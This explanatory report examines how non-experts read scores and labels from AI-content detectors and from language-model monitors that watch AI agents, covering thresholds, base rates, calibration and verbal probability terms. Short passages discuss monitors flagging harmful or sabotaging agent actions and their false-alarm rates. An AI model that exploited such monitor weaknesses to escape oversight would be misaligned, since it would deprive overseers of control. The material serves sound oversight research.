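# How Non-Experts Read Scores and Explanations from AI Detection and Monitoring Tools

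## What the tools report and what a score can mean

A detector estimates whether a piece of content is AI-generated, has been altered or breaks a rule. A monitor, often itself an AI model, watches what another AI system writes or does and flags anything that looks suspicious. Journalists run detectors on photographs from strangers, teachers on essays, and platforms on posts. Companies use monitors on AI agents that write code or handle accounts, because the agents produce work faster than a person can read it.

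The tools give their users a verdict, which may be a number, a coloured band, a label, a few sentences of explanation, or some mix of them. The user, who is usually not a statistician, then has to make a decision, for example whether to publish a photograph or hold it back, or whether to mark an essay or open a misconduct case. The verdict looks like a measurement, but how far it is one depends on the kind of tool and on arithmetic that the user never sees.

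### The kinds of tool

Image, video and audio detectors are mostly classifiers, programs trained on large collections of real and synthetic examples to sort new ones. The user sees a label such as "fake" and a percentage. Hive sells such tools to online platforms, and its manual, *Image and Video Detection*, covers two models under one service. One checks for pictures that AI made from scratch, and the other for deepfakes, in which AI has put one person's face onto another's.

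Some image tools return no verdict. FotoForensics and Forensically, both free on the web, draw maps of a picture's compression and noise, and the user has to decide whether a bright patch means that someone altered the picture or only saved the file twice. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, had two investigators with law-enforcement experience try three of these forensic tools and, on a different set of pictures, three free classifiers. With the forensic tools, the investigators caught 83 to 87% of the fakes but correctly judged only 38 to 70% of the real pictures to be real. The classifiers correctly labeled more than 90% of the real pictures but caught 48 to 70% of the fakes.

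Text detectors such as GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai return a percentage, usually a class such as AI, Mixed or Human, and highlighting over the text.

Watermark and provenance checks search for a mark that the generator left on purpose, rather than judging how the content looks. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is a pattern embedded in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. C2PA Content Credentials are signed metadata attached to a file. Google's *SynthID Detector* highlights the parts of a file most likely to carry the watermark. A positive result is strong evidence because Google DeepMind sets SynthID to very low false positive rates and allows it to give no verdict in doubtful cases, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A negative result is only weak evidence that a file was not made with AI. OpenAI warns that "not detected" in its own checker does not rule out that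 another company's model made the file, or that the metadata was lost when someone edited or shared it. OpenAI adds that even a positive result does not confirm that the content is accurate, unedited or in its proper context.

Moderation classifiers, which Hive also sells, score a post against a platform's rules, typically with one number per rule. Whether a joke is hateful is a matter of judgement, unlike whether a photograph came from a camera, so engineers train these classifiers on the opinions of human raters. A score like the one Perspective gives for toxicity therefore estimates how readers would react to a comment.

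The monitor for an AI agent is often a language model. It reads a record of what the agent wrote and did and returns a suspicion score, commonly with a written rationale. Cases that score above some threshold go to a human overseer. The model generates both the score and the rationale, and either can be wrong when the other is right.

### From a file to a label

A typical classifier loses information at nearly every step between the upload and the verdict. It cuts the input into pieces, scores each piece, combines the scores, rescales the result, compares it with a threshold and prints a label.

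Hive splits a video's picture into frames and, according to its *Audio Detection*, splits the sound into ten-second chunks. A model that receives one frame at a time gets no information about movement, so a head that turns in an impossible way won't affect its scores unless single frames also look odd.

Each piece then gets its raw output. Hive's *AI-Generated and Deepfake Content Detection Playground* prints a sample: 0.98 for "not AI-generated" and 0.02 for "AI-generated". The two add up to 1 because the software makes them. Inside a typical classifier the model first produces one unbounded number per class, and a standard formula turns these into shares of a whole:

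share for AI = e^a / (e^a + e^h)

Here a is the raw number for "AI" and h is the raw number for "human". The formula gives 0.98 both when a = 2 and h = −2 and when a = 12 and h = 8, because it uses only the difference between them, which is 4 in each case. The score therefore leaves out anything the size of the raw numbers might have shown, for instance that the image resembles nothing in the training data. The formula also does not compare the 0.98 with how often images with that score turn out to be fake.

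Combining the scores for parts of a file into one result loses more information. Hive's deepfake detector scores every face in a picture but reports only the highest score, so a group photograph with one suspicious face among thirty gets the same score as an equally suspicious portrait. Relying on the highest score also produces more false alarms as the number of parts grows. Hive recommends flagging a video as AI-generated if any frame reaches 0.9. Errors in neighbouring frames aren't quite independent, but if they were, and one authentic frame in a thousand reached 0.9, an authentic 60-frame clip would be wrongly flagged about 6% of the time. For deepfake video, Hive recommends flagging a clip if two consecutive frames, or 5% of all frames, reach 0.5.

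Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection to businesses, runs several models on a file and combines their results into one final score. According to its documentation, programmers who use the service receive each model's score and decision. Someone who sees only the final score cannot tell whether the models agreed.

People then choose the threshold at which a score counts as a flag. Hive suggests three for audio: 0.9 for general accuracy, 0.5 for users who want to miss as few fakes as possible, and 0.99 for users who want their flags to be right. A clip that scores 0.7 is flagged as fake at the 0.5 threshold but not at the other two. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 webpages through an open detector from Pangram that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). They counted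 every page that scored 0.2 or above as showing signs of AI. According to Pew's methodology, they chose this threshold so that the results would match those of Pangram's commercial model.

On Reality Defender's help page *How do I interpret model scores (%) for image, video and audio?*, Finn describes the percentage as a risk score that runs from 1 to 99 because the models' results are never certain.

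| Label | Audio | Video and images |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0–55% | 0–45% |
| Suspicious | 55–65% | 45–55% |
| AI-generated | 65–100% | 55–100% |

This scale is odd if the number is read as a probability, because a recording at 54% counts as a real human voice even though it would be slightly more likely fake than real. The company may want a higher probability before it raises an alarm, or a score of 54% may not mean that 54 of every 100 such recordings are fake. The published bands fit either explanation. They also differ by medium, so the company labels a recording at 60% suspicious but a photograph with the same score AI-generated.

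The label doesn't show how far a score is from the threshold. Recordings at 3% and 54% get the same label, while recordings at 64% and 66% get different ones. A reader who sees only the word "real" can't tell whether the case was close. Some labels report no finding at all. Reality Defender's *Media Detail*, written for programmers, lists "not applicable" and "unable to evaluate" alongside the other labels. Neither means that the tool found the file to be real, though a hurried reader could take it that way.

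### What "98% AI-generated" can mean

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines an instructor who pastes a student's essay into a detector and gets back "98% AI-generated". This number could mean at least four things.

A score could be the probability that the whole item is synthetic. GPTZero's percentage is close to this. According to GPTZero, "100% AI" expresses the model's confidence that AI wrote the whole document, not the share of sentences that AI wrote. A separate verbal label indicates the error rate. "Highly confident" means errors in under 2% of cases, "moderately confident" means around 10%, and "uncertain" means 14% or more.

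A score could be the share of the item that looks synthetic. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) explains that a score of 30% on a ten-page paper means that about three pages show patterns typical of a language model. The 30% does not measure the tool's confidence about those three pages.

A score could be the probability that the writer used any AI, or used more than a set limit. Originality.ai has a setting called AI Allowance, and Gillham's *Is That Text AI or Not* gives the example of a text that the model rates, with 72% confidence, as containing more than 15% AI writing. Nearly all of that text could still be the author's own.

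The score could also be an uncalibrated model score, which ranks items from less to more suspicious but doesn't correspond to how often anything happens in the world. The formula with a and h above produces uncalibrated scores unless someone has checked and corrected them against real cases.

Tools that make no mistakes can still give the same essay very different scores, because they measure different things. Suppose a student submits a 2,000-word essay that includes one 200-word paragraph from a chatbot. A tool that reports the probability that the whole text is synthetic would show about 0%, one that reports the synthetic share would show 10%, and one that reports the probability of any AI use would show about 100%. An instructor who mistakes one measure for another may accuse the student of having written none of the essay, or may miss the AI use.

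Some vendors acknowledge that percentage scores can be ambiguous. One reason GPTZero gives for adding a Mixed class is that, without it, 50% could mean either an even chance that AI wrote the text or that AI wrote half of it. Reality Defender's help-centre page *Results, Scores, Explainability* lists the question of whether 80% means that 80% of the content is AI-generated. At Originality.ai, the meaning depends on the product. Gillham describes the percentage from the 5.0 models as the share of a text that involves AI, whereas 60% from the company's Multi Language model is its confidence in the label and does not measure how much of the text is original.

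The percentage from Bitmind, a free image classifier, is also easy to misread because it measures confidence in whichever label the tool has printed. A score of 95% next to "real" indicates that an image is almost certainly real, while 95% from DecopyAI or FaceOnLive, two similar free tools, indicates that it is almost certainly fake. Rettinger and colleagues had to reverse Bitmind's scores before they could compare the three tools.

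### Error rates, base rates and calibration

Even a reader who knows what the number refers to needs three quantities to work out how much to believe a flag.

The detection rate is the share of truly fake, machine-written or harmful cases that the tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Both describe the tool at one threshold and are calculated from cases whose true status is already known. A reader who sees a flag doesn't know the case's true status and wants to know what share of flags are right. To work that out, the reader also needs the base rate, which is the share of all checked cases that are truly fake, machine-written or harmful.

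Suppose, for example, that a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% checks two sets of 1,000 images. In one set, 5% of the images are fake, and in the other, half are.

| | 5% fake | Half fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake images | 50 | 500 |
| Fakes flagged | 45 | 450 |
| Real images | 950 | 500 |
| Real images flagged | 95 | 50 |
| All flags | 140 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 90% |

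Where fakes are rare, two flags in three are false alarms, because even a tenth of 950 real images outnumbers the 45 fakes that the detector caught. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The reliability of an unflagged result changes in the opposite direction, falling as fakes become more common. When 5% of the images are fake, 5 of the 860 that pass are fake, well under 1%. When half are fake, 50 of the 500 that pass are fake, or 10%.

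Accuracy, the figure vendors often publish, doesn't show any of this. The detector gets 900 of 1,000 images right in both columns, so it is 90% accurate in both. A program that never flags anything would be 95% accurate in the first column. Agreement rates also make tools look better than they are. Pew Research Center checked its open detector against Pangram's commercial one and found that they agreed on 96% of pages. But most pages are human-written, and the study's Cohen's kappa of 0.61, which corrects for chance agreement, implies that two tools flagging pages at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on about 90%.

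Base rates vary widely between settings. In the Pew sample for July 2026, 10% of webpages showed signs of AI writing, but among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, over a third did. On .edu and .gov sites, the share in 2026 was around 1%. Bestvater and colleagues also ran the detector on pages collected before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged about 1% of .com pages and about 0.5% of .edu pages. Nearly all of those flags must have been false. In early 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 1.0% of .edu pages. If the false positive rates had not changed, roughly one flag in nine was false on .com sites and about one in two on .edu sites.

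The base rate can be far lower still for monitors of AI agents. If an agent takes a million actions and 100 of them are harmful, a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequency, so that about 80% of the cases scored 80% are truly positive. Calibration depends on both the tool and the population it is used on. Suppose the detector in the table printed "90%" next to every flag. On the set where half the images are fake, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 450 of its 500 flags would be right. On the set with 5% fakes, only 32% of its flags would be right. Schnell makes the same point about classrooms: if a vendor calibrates a tool on equal numbers of human and machine texts, its percentages may not hold in a class where few students cheat, or in one where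 most do.

Some scores are badly calibrated even on an ordinary test set. In the test by Rettinger and colleagues, DecopyAI missed 47 of 90 fakes and gave them an average score of 4%, which a reader would take as near-certainty that the picture was real. Its false alarms averaged 94%, higher than the 88% average for the fakes it caught. There were only about four false alarms, too few to draw conclusions from, but 47 misses are enough. The scores also clustered at the two ends of the scale, so hardly any picture got a middling score that might have prompted a second look.

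### Why a published accuracy figure may not hold

Pangram puts its accuracy at 99.98%, and Originality.ai claims 99% or more for its main models. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, notes that such claims are hard to verify because they rest on private data and methods. Even if the claims are honest, each comes from one test with its own items, threshold and date. Reality Defender concedes that a single accuracy number captures one moment.

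Compression and shrinking are the most common ways a picture ends up outside the range a classifier was tested on. Classifiers rely on fine statistical traces in the pixels, and platforms discard fine detail when they make files smaller. In the study by Rettinger and colleagues, each of the three classifiers caught only 44 to 52% of fakes under 500 pixels on the longest side. FaceOnLive, the best of them, caught 52% of these small fakes and at least 95% of the larger ones. Size may not be the only cause, since some generators only produce small pictures and may be harder to detect anyway. The human investigator caught 94% of the small fakes.

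Harmless editing causes the opposite error. InVID & WeVerify, a forensic browser plug-in popular with fact-checkers, cleared just 38% of real pictures in a test set where about half the real pictures had been through routine changes such as cropping or brightening. Reality Defender tells its customers that colour correction or noise removal can trigger a low-level result on authentic media.

New generators are a worse problem because the score doesn't show when an image comes from one. Rettinger and colleagues tested ten images from HeyGen, a commercial maker of talking avatars, and all three classifiers labeled all ten as real. DecopyAI's average score for them was 0.05%.

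Text detectors now perform very well on the kind of text usually used to test them. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words each, and Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. The three missed at most 2 of 297 AI passages written from a simple prompt. When Epoch AI showed the AI models five samples of an author's work and asked for a new piece in that style, the detectors missed 10 to 18% of the passages. They missed about a quarter of the imitated scientific writing. Chicago Booth also reports that the commercial detectors in the audit by Jabarian and Imas were less accurate on passages under 50 words.

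An average can also hide which writing gets wrongly flagged. Originality.ai flagged 4% of Epoch AI's human-written passages overall, but 10% of the fiction and 1% of everything else. A 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell recounts, found a much larger gap. Seven detectors of that time flagged an average of 61% of 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. The rate fell to 12% after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, so AI help made the essays look more human. The detectors relied on predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words. Other researchers later built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test and found no such disadvantage for non-native speakers, which suggests that the problem came from a mismatch between the tools and the writers and need not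 recur.

Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that some false accusations would remain however well a detector was engineered. Suppose a fraction p of students write prose whose statistical distance from an AI system's output is at most δ, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A detector that catches a fraction d of AI-written essays must then flag at least p × (d − δ) of all honest essays. With p = 10%, δ = 0.05 and d = 80%, that is at least 7.5%, or 750 false accusations for every 10,000 honest essays.

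The inequality is sound, but Garland's inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured p or δ at a real university. Epoch AI's results imply that the overlap between 500-word passages by published authors and plainly prompted AI text is now close to zero. But those authors were well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. The sample included no second-language students, whose short answers to a narrow question would overlap most with AI text.

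## How people read percentages, verbal bands and error rates

Even when a vendor defines its score exactly and publishes honest error rates, two people can read the same verdict and form quite different ideas of how likely it is that an essay or photograph is fake. Psychologists have studied this kind of misreading for decades, using climate reports, intelligence assessments, avalanche forecasts and medical tests. Experiments with detector verdicts are much rarer, so most of the evidence comes from those other fields.

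### What people take "likely" to mean

A band such as "likely AI-generated" is useful only if readers take it to mean roughly the probability the vendor intended, and often they don't. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study set in Scotland, compared people who use avalanche forecasts with the professionals who write them. Users' figures for "likely" ranged from below 10% to 100%. The two groups' averages matched well, but that doesn't help much when one person reads one forecast, and the forecasters also disagreed among themselves. Ten of the 19 took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and the lowest estimate was that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Some forecasters may regard even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche as high. Something similar could happen with monitors for AI agents, since a 10% chance of sabotage is also alarming.

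According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person tends to use words like "likely" fairly consistently, but one person's "likely" may start at 50% and another's at 75%. Some studies dispute that individuals are even this consistent. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, cite weather forecasters who had learned to attach set numbers to set phrases but still varied when the context changed. Two teachers on a misconduct panel could agree that an essay is "likely" machine-written without realizing that they mean different probabilities.

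Organisations have tried to standardise words such as "likely" by issuing official scales, but the scales differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several of them. "Likely" means 66 to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66 to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 60 to 90% for NATO, and 55 to 80% for US intelligence analysts. A probability of 85% is therefore "likely" on the first three scales but above the "likely" range on the fourth.

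Readers don't necessarily adopt a published scale for terms like "very likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "very likely" as a probability of 90% or more. The psychologist David Budescu and his collaborators asked over 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries what they thought the authors meant by eight sentences from IPCC reports. One sentence said that heat waves would very likely become more frequent. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, only a small minority gave that sentence a probability above 90%, and the vast majority put it at around 70%.

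Readers also pull low probabilities towards the middle, taking them to be higher than intended. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that people's ranges for different terms overlap heavily, and that some studies have even found people putting terms in the wrong order. If people read detector bands the same way, and a vendor reserves "very likely AI-generated" for texts on which it errs one time in twenty, readers will expect about six errors in twenty. They will also be too suspicious of texts that the tool rates as very unlikely to be AI-generated.

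Negative wording makes people disagree more about what a phrase means. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, people's best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is a reason to prefer "likely human-written" to "unlikely to be AI-generated", but confirming it would require comparing the two phrases on real verdicts.

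### Printing the number beside the word

The obvious remedy is to give a number as well as the verbal phrase, and Wintle and colleagues tested where to put the number. They showed 924 people, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports, including a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would very likely deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind.

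One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to a table of official ranges, and a third could hover over a word to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets right after the word.

The researchers measured the overlap between each participant's range and the official one as a share of the total span of the two. For example, if a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the official range is 5 to 20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

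| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the hover text did so little partly because about half the people never used them. Those who opened the table did so for only two of the eight sentences on average. Even among people who used the link or the hover text at least once, the overlap was no more than 44% for the link and 49% for the hover text. In an earlier IPCC study that Wintle and colleagues describe, participants clicked through to the table one time in eight. Detector vendors commonly explain their bands on a separate help page, the arrangement that worked worst here.

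Printing words and numbers together also helped in the 24-country study, where it doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported in SciDev.Net that even with the numbers in front of them, only 40% of people gave figures that matched the IPCC's definitions. Budescu told them that some respondents' beliefs about the climate may have influenced their estimates, although the researchers had stressed that they were not asking for opinions. Similarly, a teacher's existing suspicion of a student may influence how they read a detector's band.

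The IPCC's ranges were also confusing because they overlap. "Likely" means anything above 66%, which includes everything that is "very likely" (above 90%), but a reader could reasonably suppose that "likely" stops at 90%. Wintle and colleagues think this partly explains why people did better with the American scale, whose ranges don't overlap. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors give a narrower range where the data justified one, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

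When a Canadian intelligence unit began to write phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)", its analysts at first objected that numbers, especially percentages, would look like scientific measurements. They got used to the practice over the eight-year trial. Their objection applies more strongly to detectors, because a detector's numbers are calculated but may still not be probabilities.

### The five bands of OpenAI's classifier

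An early text detector shows what can go wrong when a vendor attaches verbal labels to scores. In January 2023 OpenAI released a free classifier that sorted texts into five bands. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* lists the score limits of each band and the shares of human and AI text that fell into it when OpenAI ran the tool on a deliberately hard set of English texts. The last two columns use those shares to calculate how often a text in each band would be AI-written if half of all the texts were AI-written, and if a tenth were.

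| Band: AI-generated? | Score | Share of human texts | Share of AI texts | Truly AI, if half are | Truly AI, if a tenth are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Unlikely | 0.1–0.45 | 15% | 10% | 40% | 7% |
| Unclear | 0.45–0.9 | 50% | 34% | 40% | 7% |
| Possibly | 0.9–0.98 | 21% | 28% | 57% | 13% |
| Likely | above 0.98 | 9% | 26% | 74% | 24% |

In the evenly mixed pile, AI wrote nearly three in ten of the texts that the tool called "very unlikely" to be AI-generated. "Unlikely" and "unclear" provided the same evidence, although they look like different findings, because human texts were about one and a half times as likely as AI texts to get each label. The word "likely" fits a 74% chance that AI wrote a text fairly well, but not the 24% chance that a teacher would have faced if most students had written their own essays.

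Adding the score in brackets would have misled readers more here. "Likely AI-generated (over 98%)" suggests near-certainty, but the true probability was at most 74% in these two piles. Numbers helped readers of climate and intelligence reports because those numbers were probabilities. An uncalibrated score can't be read that way, so readers are better off with only the vague word.

OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) warned that the tool could be extremely confident in a wrong prediction when a text differed from its training data, and that it should not be the main basis for a decision. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy. Today's text detectors make far fewer mistakes, but the right wording for a vendor's verbal bands still depends on the base rate.

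Labels also have connotations unrelated to probability. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, reviews earlier work in which people correctly took "AI Generated" to describe how something was made, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. In another study it reviews, labels lowered trust in headlines, even true ones, because participants assumed that AI had written the whole text. The labels specified neither intent nor how much of the text AI had written.

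### Counts in place of percentages

A reader who understands the band or the score still has to combine it with the base rate, and people are bad at this. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, argued that much of the difficulty comes from the use of percentages. They proposed replacing them with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from one group.

In the earlier example of 1,000 images with 5% fakes, a reader who gets percentages has to multiply 5% by the 90% detection rate, multiply 95% by the 10% false positive rate, add the two results and divide the first product by the sum. A reader who gets counts, 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, only has to see that 45 of 140 flagged images are fake. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader doesn't have to apply it separately.

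Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, the formula for combining such figures. In one problem, about breast cancer screening, the right answer was that 8 of 103 women with a positive result have cancer. Each student solved each problem in two versions a week apart and wrote down the working. The researchers gave credit only if the answer was exact, apart from rounding, and the working showed a valid method. Students got 16% of the problems right with percentages and 46% with counts. In a shorter version that needed fewer steps, they got 28% and 50% right.

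For the detector, the right answer is 32%. The students' most common wrong method, multiplying the base rate by the detection rate, would give 4.5%. Others took the detection rate itself as the answer, which would give 90%, or subtracted the false positive rate from it, which would give 80%. A vendor who advertises a 90% detection rate invites readers to mistake that figure for the answer.

People reason better with whole numbers that belong to a single group. Just mentioning a group didn't help at all in a second study, with 15 students in Konstanz, where Gigerenzer and Hoffrage worded some problems as "1% of women have breast cancer" instead of "the probability is 1%". Counts also help physicians, 46% of whom reached the right answer with them (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999).

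Later research has found the same effect but much lower scores. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) pooled 90 comparisons from 30 papers and concluded that counts help. According to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018), the published version of that meta-analysis found that, on average, 4% of people solved the problems with percentages and only 24% with counts.

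Weber and colleagues found that many of those people had converted the counts back into probabilities and then failed at the harder calculation. They attribute this to habit, because German schools, like those elsewhere, teach probability mostly through percentages and fractions, and students may feel that a solution in plain counts isn't proper mathematics.

Among ordinary adults, the gain from using counts instead of percentages can disappear. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 people, using medical screening problems. With the wording from earlier studies, only 1 to 4% of people solved the problems when the numbers were given as counts, about as few as with percentages. The researchers then kept the numbers but reworded the text, tying every count to its group and linking the counts with phrases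 such as "In addition to those 12 women", so that readers could see which numbers to add. With the new wording, between 10 and 28% got the answer right.

The participants couldn't work out from the description which numbers to use, and in the first experiment many simply repeated the base rate. Arithmetic wasn't the obstacle, since 87% of the participants in one of the experiments solved a plain arithmetic problem. A vendor that changes its percentages to counts but leaves the rest of a confusing paragraph alone should therefore expect little improvement.

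In *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, counts stopped helping when participants had to keep letters in memory at the same time. This matters for detectors because people who check content at work often have other things on their minds. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) also point out in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* that the research before theirs had dealt only with a single cue that has two possible values, such as a positive or negative test. A detector's flag fits that pattern, but a score of 73% or a set of three detectors that disagree does not.

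### When readers hear only one error rate

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, tested what people do when they know how often a detector flags real items but not how often it misses fakes. They recruited 400 Americans online, 390 of whom gave valid responses. Each participant judged 32 photographs of faces with the help of one detector, then repeated the task with another.

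The researchers invented both detectors and made up their verdicts. Each detector was correct for half of the synthetic faces and half of the real ones, so its verdicts carried no information. The detectors differed only in how the researchers described them: one with a false positive rate of 3%, the other with a rate of 30%. The researchers did not tell participants how many fakes either detector would miss.

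Before they started, half the participants read two accounts of harm from deepfakes, one about a fake kidnapping staged to extort a ransom and one about cyberbullying. The accounts were meant to make the risk feel high. The other half, the low-risk group, read nothing.

| Verdicts that participants followed | Stated rate 3% | Stated rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk group, "synthetic" | 59% | 53% |
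| Low-risk group, "real" | 67% | 74% |
| High-risk group, "synthetic" | 57% | 63% |
| High-risk group, "real" | 70% | 72% |

The first row is expected, since people who hear that a tool often flags real photographs should be more sceptical of its flags. The second row is more surprising, because the same people trusted the error-prone detector more when it called a face real. Zhou and colleagues suggest that participants guessed the missing error rate, reasoning that a detector with so many false alarms must be over-sensitive and so probably doesn't let many fakes through.

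Whether that inference is sound depends on why the false positive rate is high. Suppose that half the pictures are fake and that a detector catches 80% of fakes with a false positive rate of 3%. Its "real" verdicts are then right 83% of the time. If someone lowers its threshold, both rates rise, perhaps to 98% and 30%, and its "real" verdicts become right 97% of the time. But if a worse detector also catches 80% of fakes and flags 30% of real pictures, its "real" verdicts are right only 78% of the time. The participants had no way of knowing whether a high false positive rate came from a lower threshold or a worse detector.

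A simpler possibility is that people didn't reason about missed fakes, and that hearing that a tool mistakes real faces for fake ones just made them more willing to answer "real" for every face. In the low-risk group, participants called 41% of flagged faces real with the 3% detector and 47% with the 30% detector. For unflagged faces, the share rose by about the same amount, from 67% to 74%.

In the high-risk group, participants followed "synthetic" verdicts more often when the detector had the higher false positive rate. This reversal is statistically solid, but the small difference for "real" verdicts could have been chance. Zhou and colleagues read the reversal as caution: people who worry about deepfakes may prefer a tool that raises too many alarms to one that misses some fakes. This explanation is not well supported, because the accounts of harm don't seem to have made participants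 more worried. On a questionnaire at the end, the high-risk group rated the danger of synthetic images at 4.78 out of 7, and the low-risk group rated it at 4.90. The worry may have worn off by then, or the accounts may have changed people's answers in some other way.

The instructions also misdescribed the false positive rate. To illustrate a rate of 30%, the researchers told participants that of 100 photos the tool identified as fake, only 30 were actually real. That is the share of flags that are wrong, not the false positive rate. Ordinary readers are likely to confuse the two as well, since even researchers who study detectors can.

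Taken literally, the illustration meant that 97 of every 100 flags were right for the 3% detector and 70 of every 100 for the 30% detector, so participants would have done best to follow every flag from either one. They followed a little over half. The stated error rate was ten times higher for the second detector, but this shifted people's answers by seven points at most. One reason may be that participants trusted neither tool. Their average trust was 3.75 out of 7 for the 3% detector and 3.62 for the 30% detector, both on the distrustful side of the scale.

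### Unflagged content gains credibility

In all four comparisons, participants followed "real" verdicts more often than "synthetic" ones. Zhou and colleagues link this to the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some items make people more inclined to believe items without warnings.

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began to mark some false stories as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false news headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried this warning. Compared with a control group that saw no warnings, these participants believed those six headlines somewhat less, but they rated the other headlines, including the six false ones without a warning, as more accurate.

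Trusting unmarked headlines more need not be a mistake. If half of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers mark a fifth of the false ones, 90 headlines remain unmarked, of which 50 are true. A reader who believes this should raise the probability that an unmarked headline is true from 50% to 56%. A reader who believes that fact-checkers mark four-fifths of the false ones should raise it to 83%. Pennycook and colleagues' formal model works the same way and also allows for errors by the fact-checkers. Readers go wrong when they overestimate how much has been checked, and a substantial share of participants thought the unmarked headlines had passed a check.

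In a second experiment, the researchers asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The effect appeared again with a plainer "FALSE" label. When another group also saw some true headlines marked "TRUE", the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because readers no longer had reason to think that an unmarked headline had been checked and found true.

The same reasoning applies to a platform that labels AI-generated pictures when it finds a watermark or the right metadata. A missing label is only weak evidence that a picture is real, but users who see labels on some pictures may assume the rest are photographs. A newsroom that runs its own detector on a picture knows it was checked, so a clean result from a good detector is a reason to believe the picture is real.

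The deepfake experiment is only loosely comparable. Every face there carried a verdict, either "real" or "synthetic", so no participant had to interpret a missing verdict. Zhou and colleagues also did not include a group that judged the faces without verdicts. Their participants may have followed "real" verdicts more often because most of the faces looked real to them.

### Doubt expressed in sentences

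Monitors and other tools built on language models can express doubt in ordinary sentences. In 2024 Kim and colleagues studied AI answers that opened with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which compares percentages, category labels and sentences as confidence indicators for chatbots, reports that these phrases changed how much people trusted and relied on the answers, but that the effect depended heavily on the exact wording. A vendor can't assume that two sentences expressing the same doubt will have the same effect.

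*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedged wording lowered users' confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but didn't improve their accuracy, because they doubted good answers along with bad ones. Percentages have a somewhat better record. Some studies from before chatbots found that they improved people's performance or brought their trust closer to the tool's actual reliability. But the same review recounts a case in which such information didn't lead to better decisions, because users struggled with the same cases on which the AI had low confidence.

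The effect of an uncertainty display also depends on which part of an answer it covers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decision-making with a language model's help, compared uncertainty marks on individual words with a single statement about the whole answer. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, but no better at spotting its errors. A statement about the whole answer made them less confident in their own conclusions. A third format, which attached uncertainty to the relations within an answer, led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the display as a check already done for them. Text detectors that highlight suspicious sentences could have a similar effect on teachers, but the experiment didn't involve detectors.

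A language model's stated confidence can be wrong, and the answer format affects how often. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on questions it should have been uncertain about. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to choose a number on a scale where 5 meant certain. If a monitor behaves the same way, an overseer who reads only the number will miss most of the doubt expressed in words.

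## When people follow a verdict and when they override it

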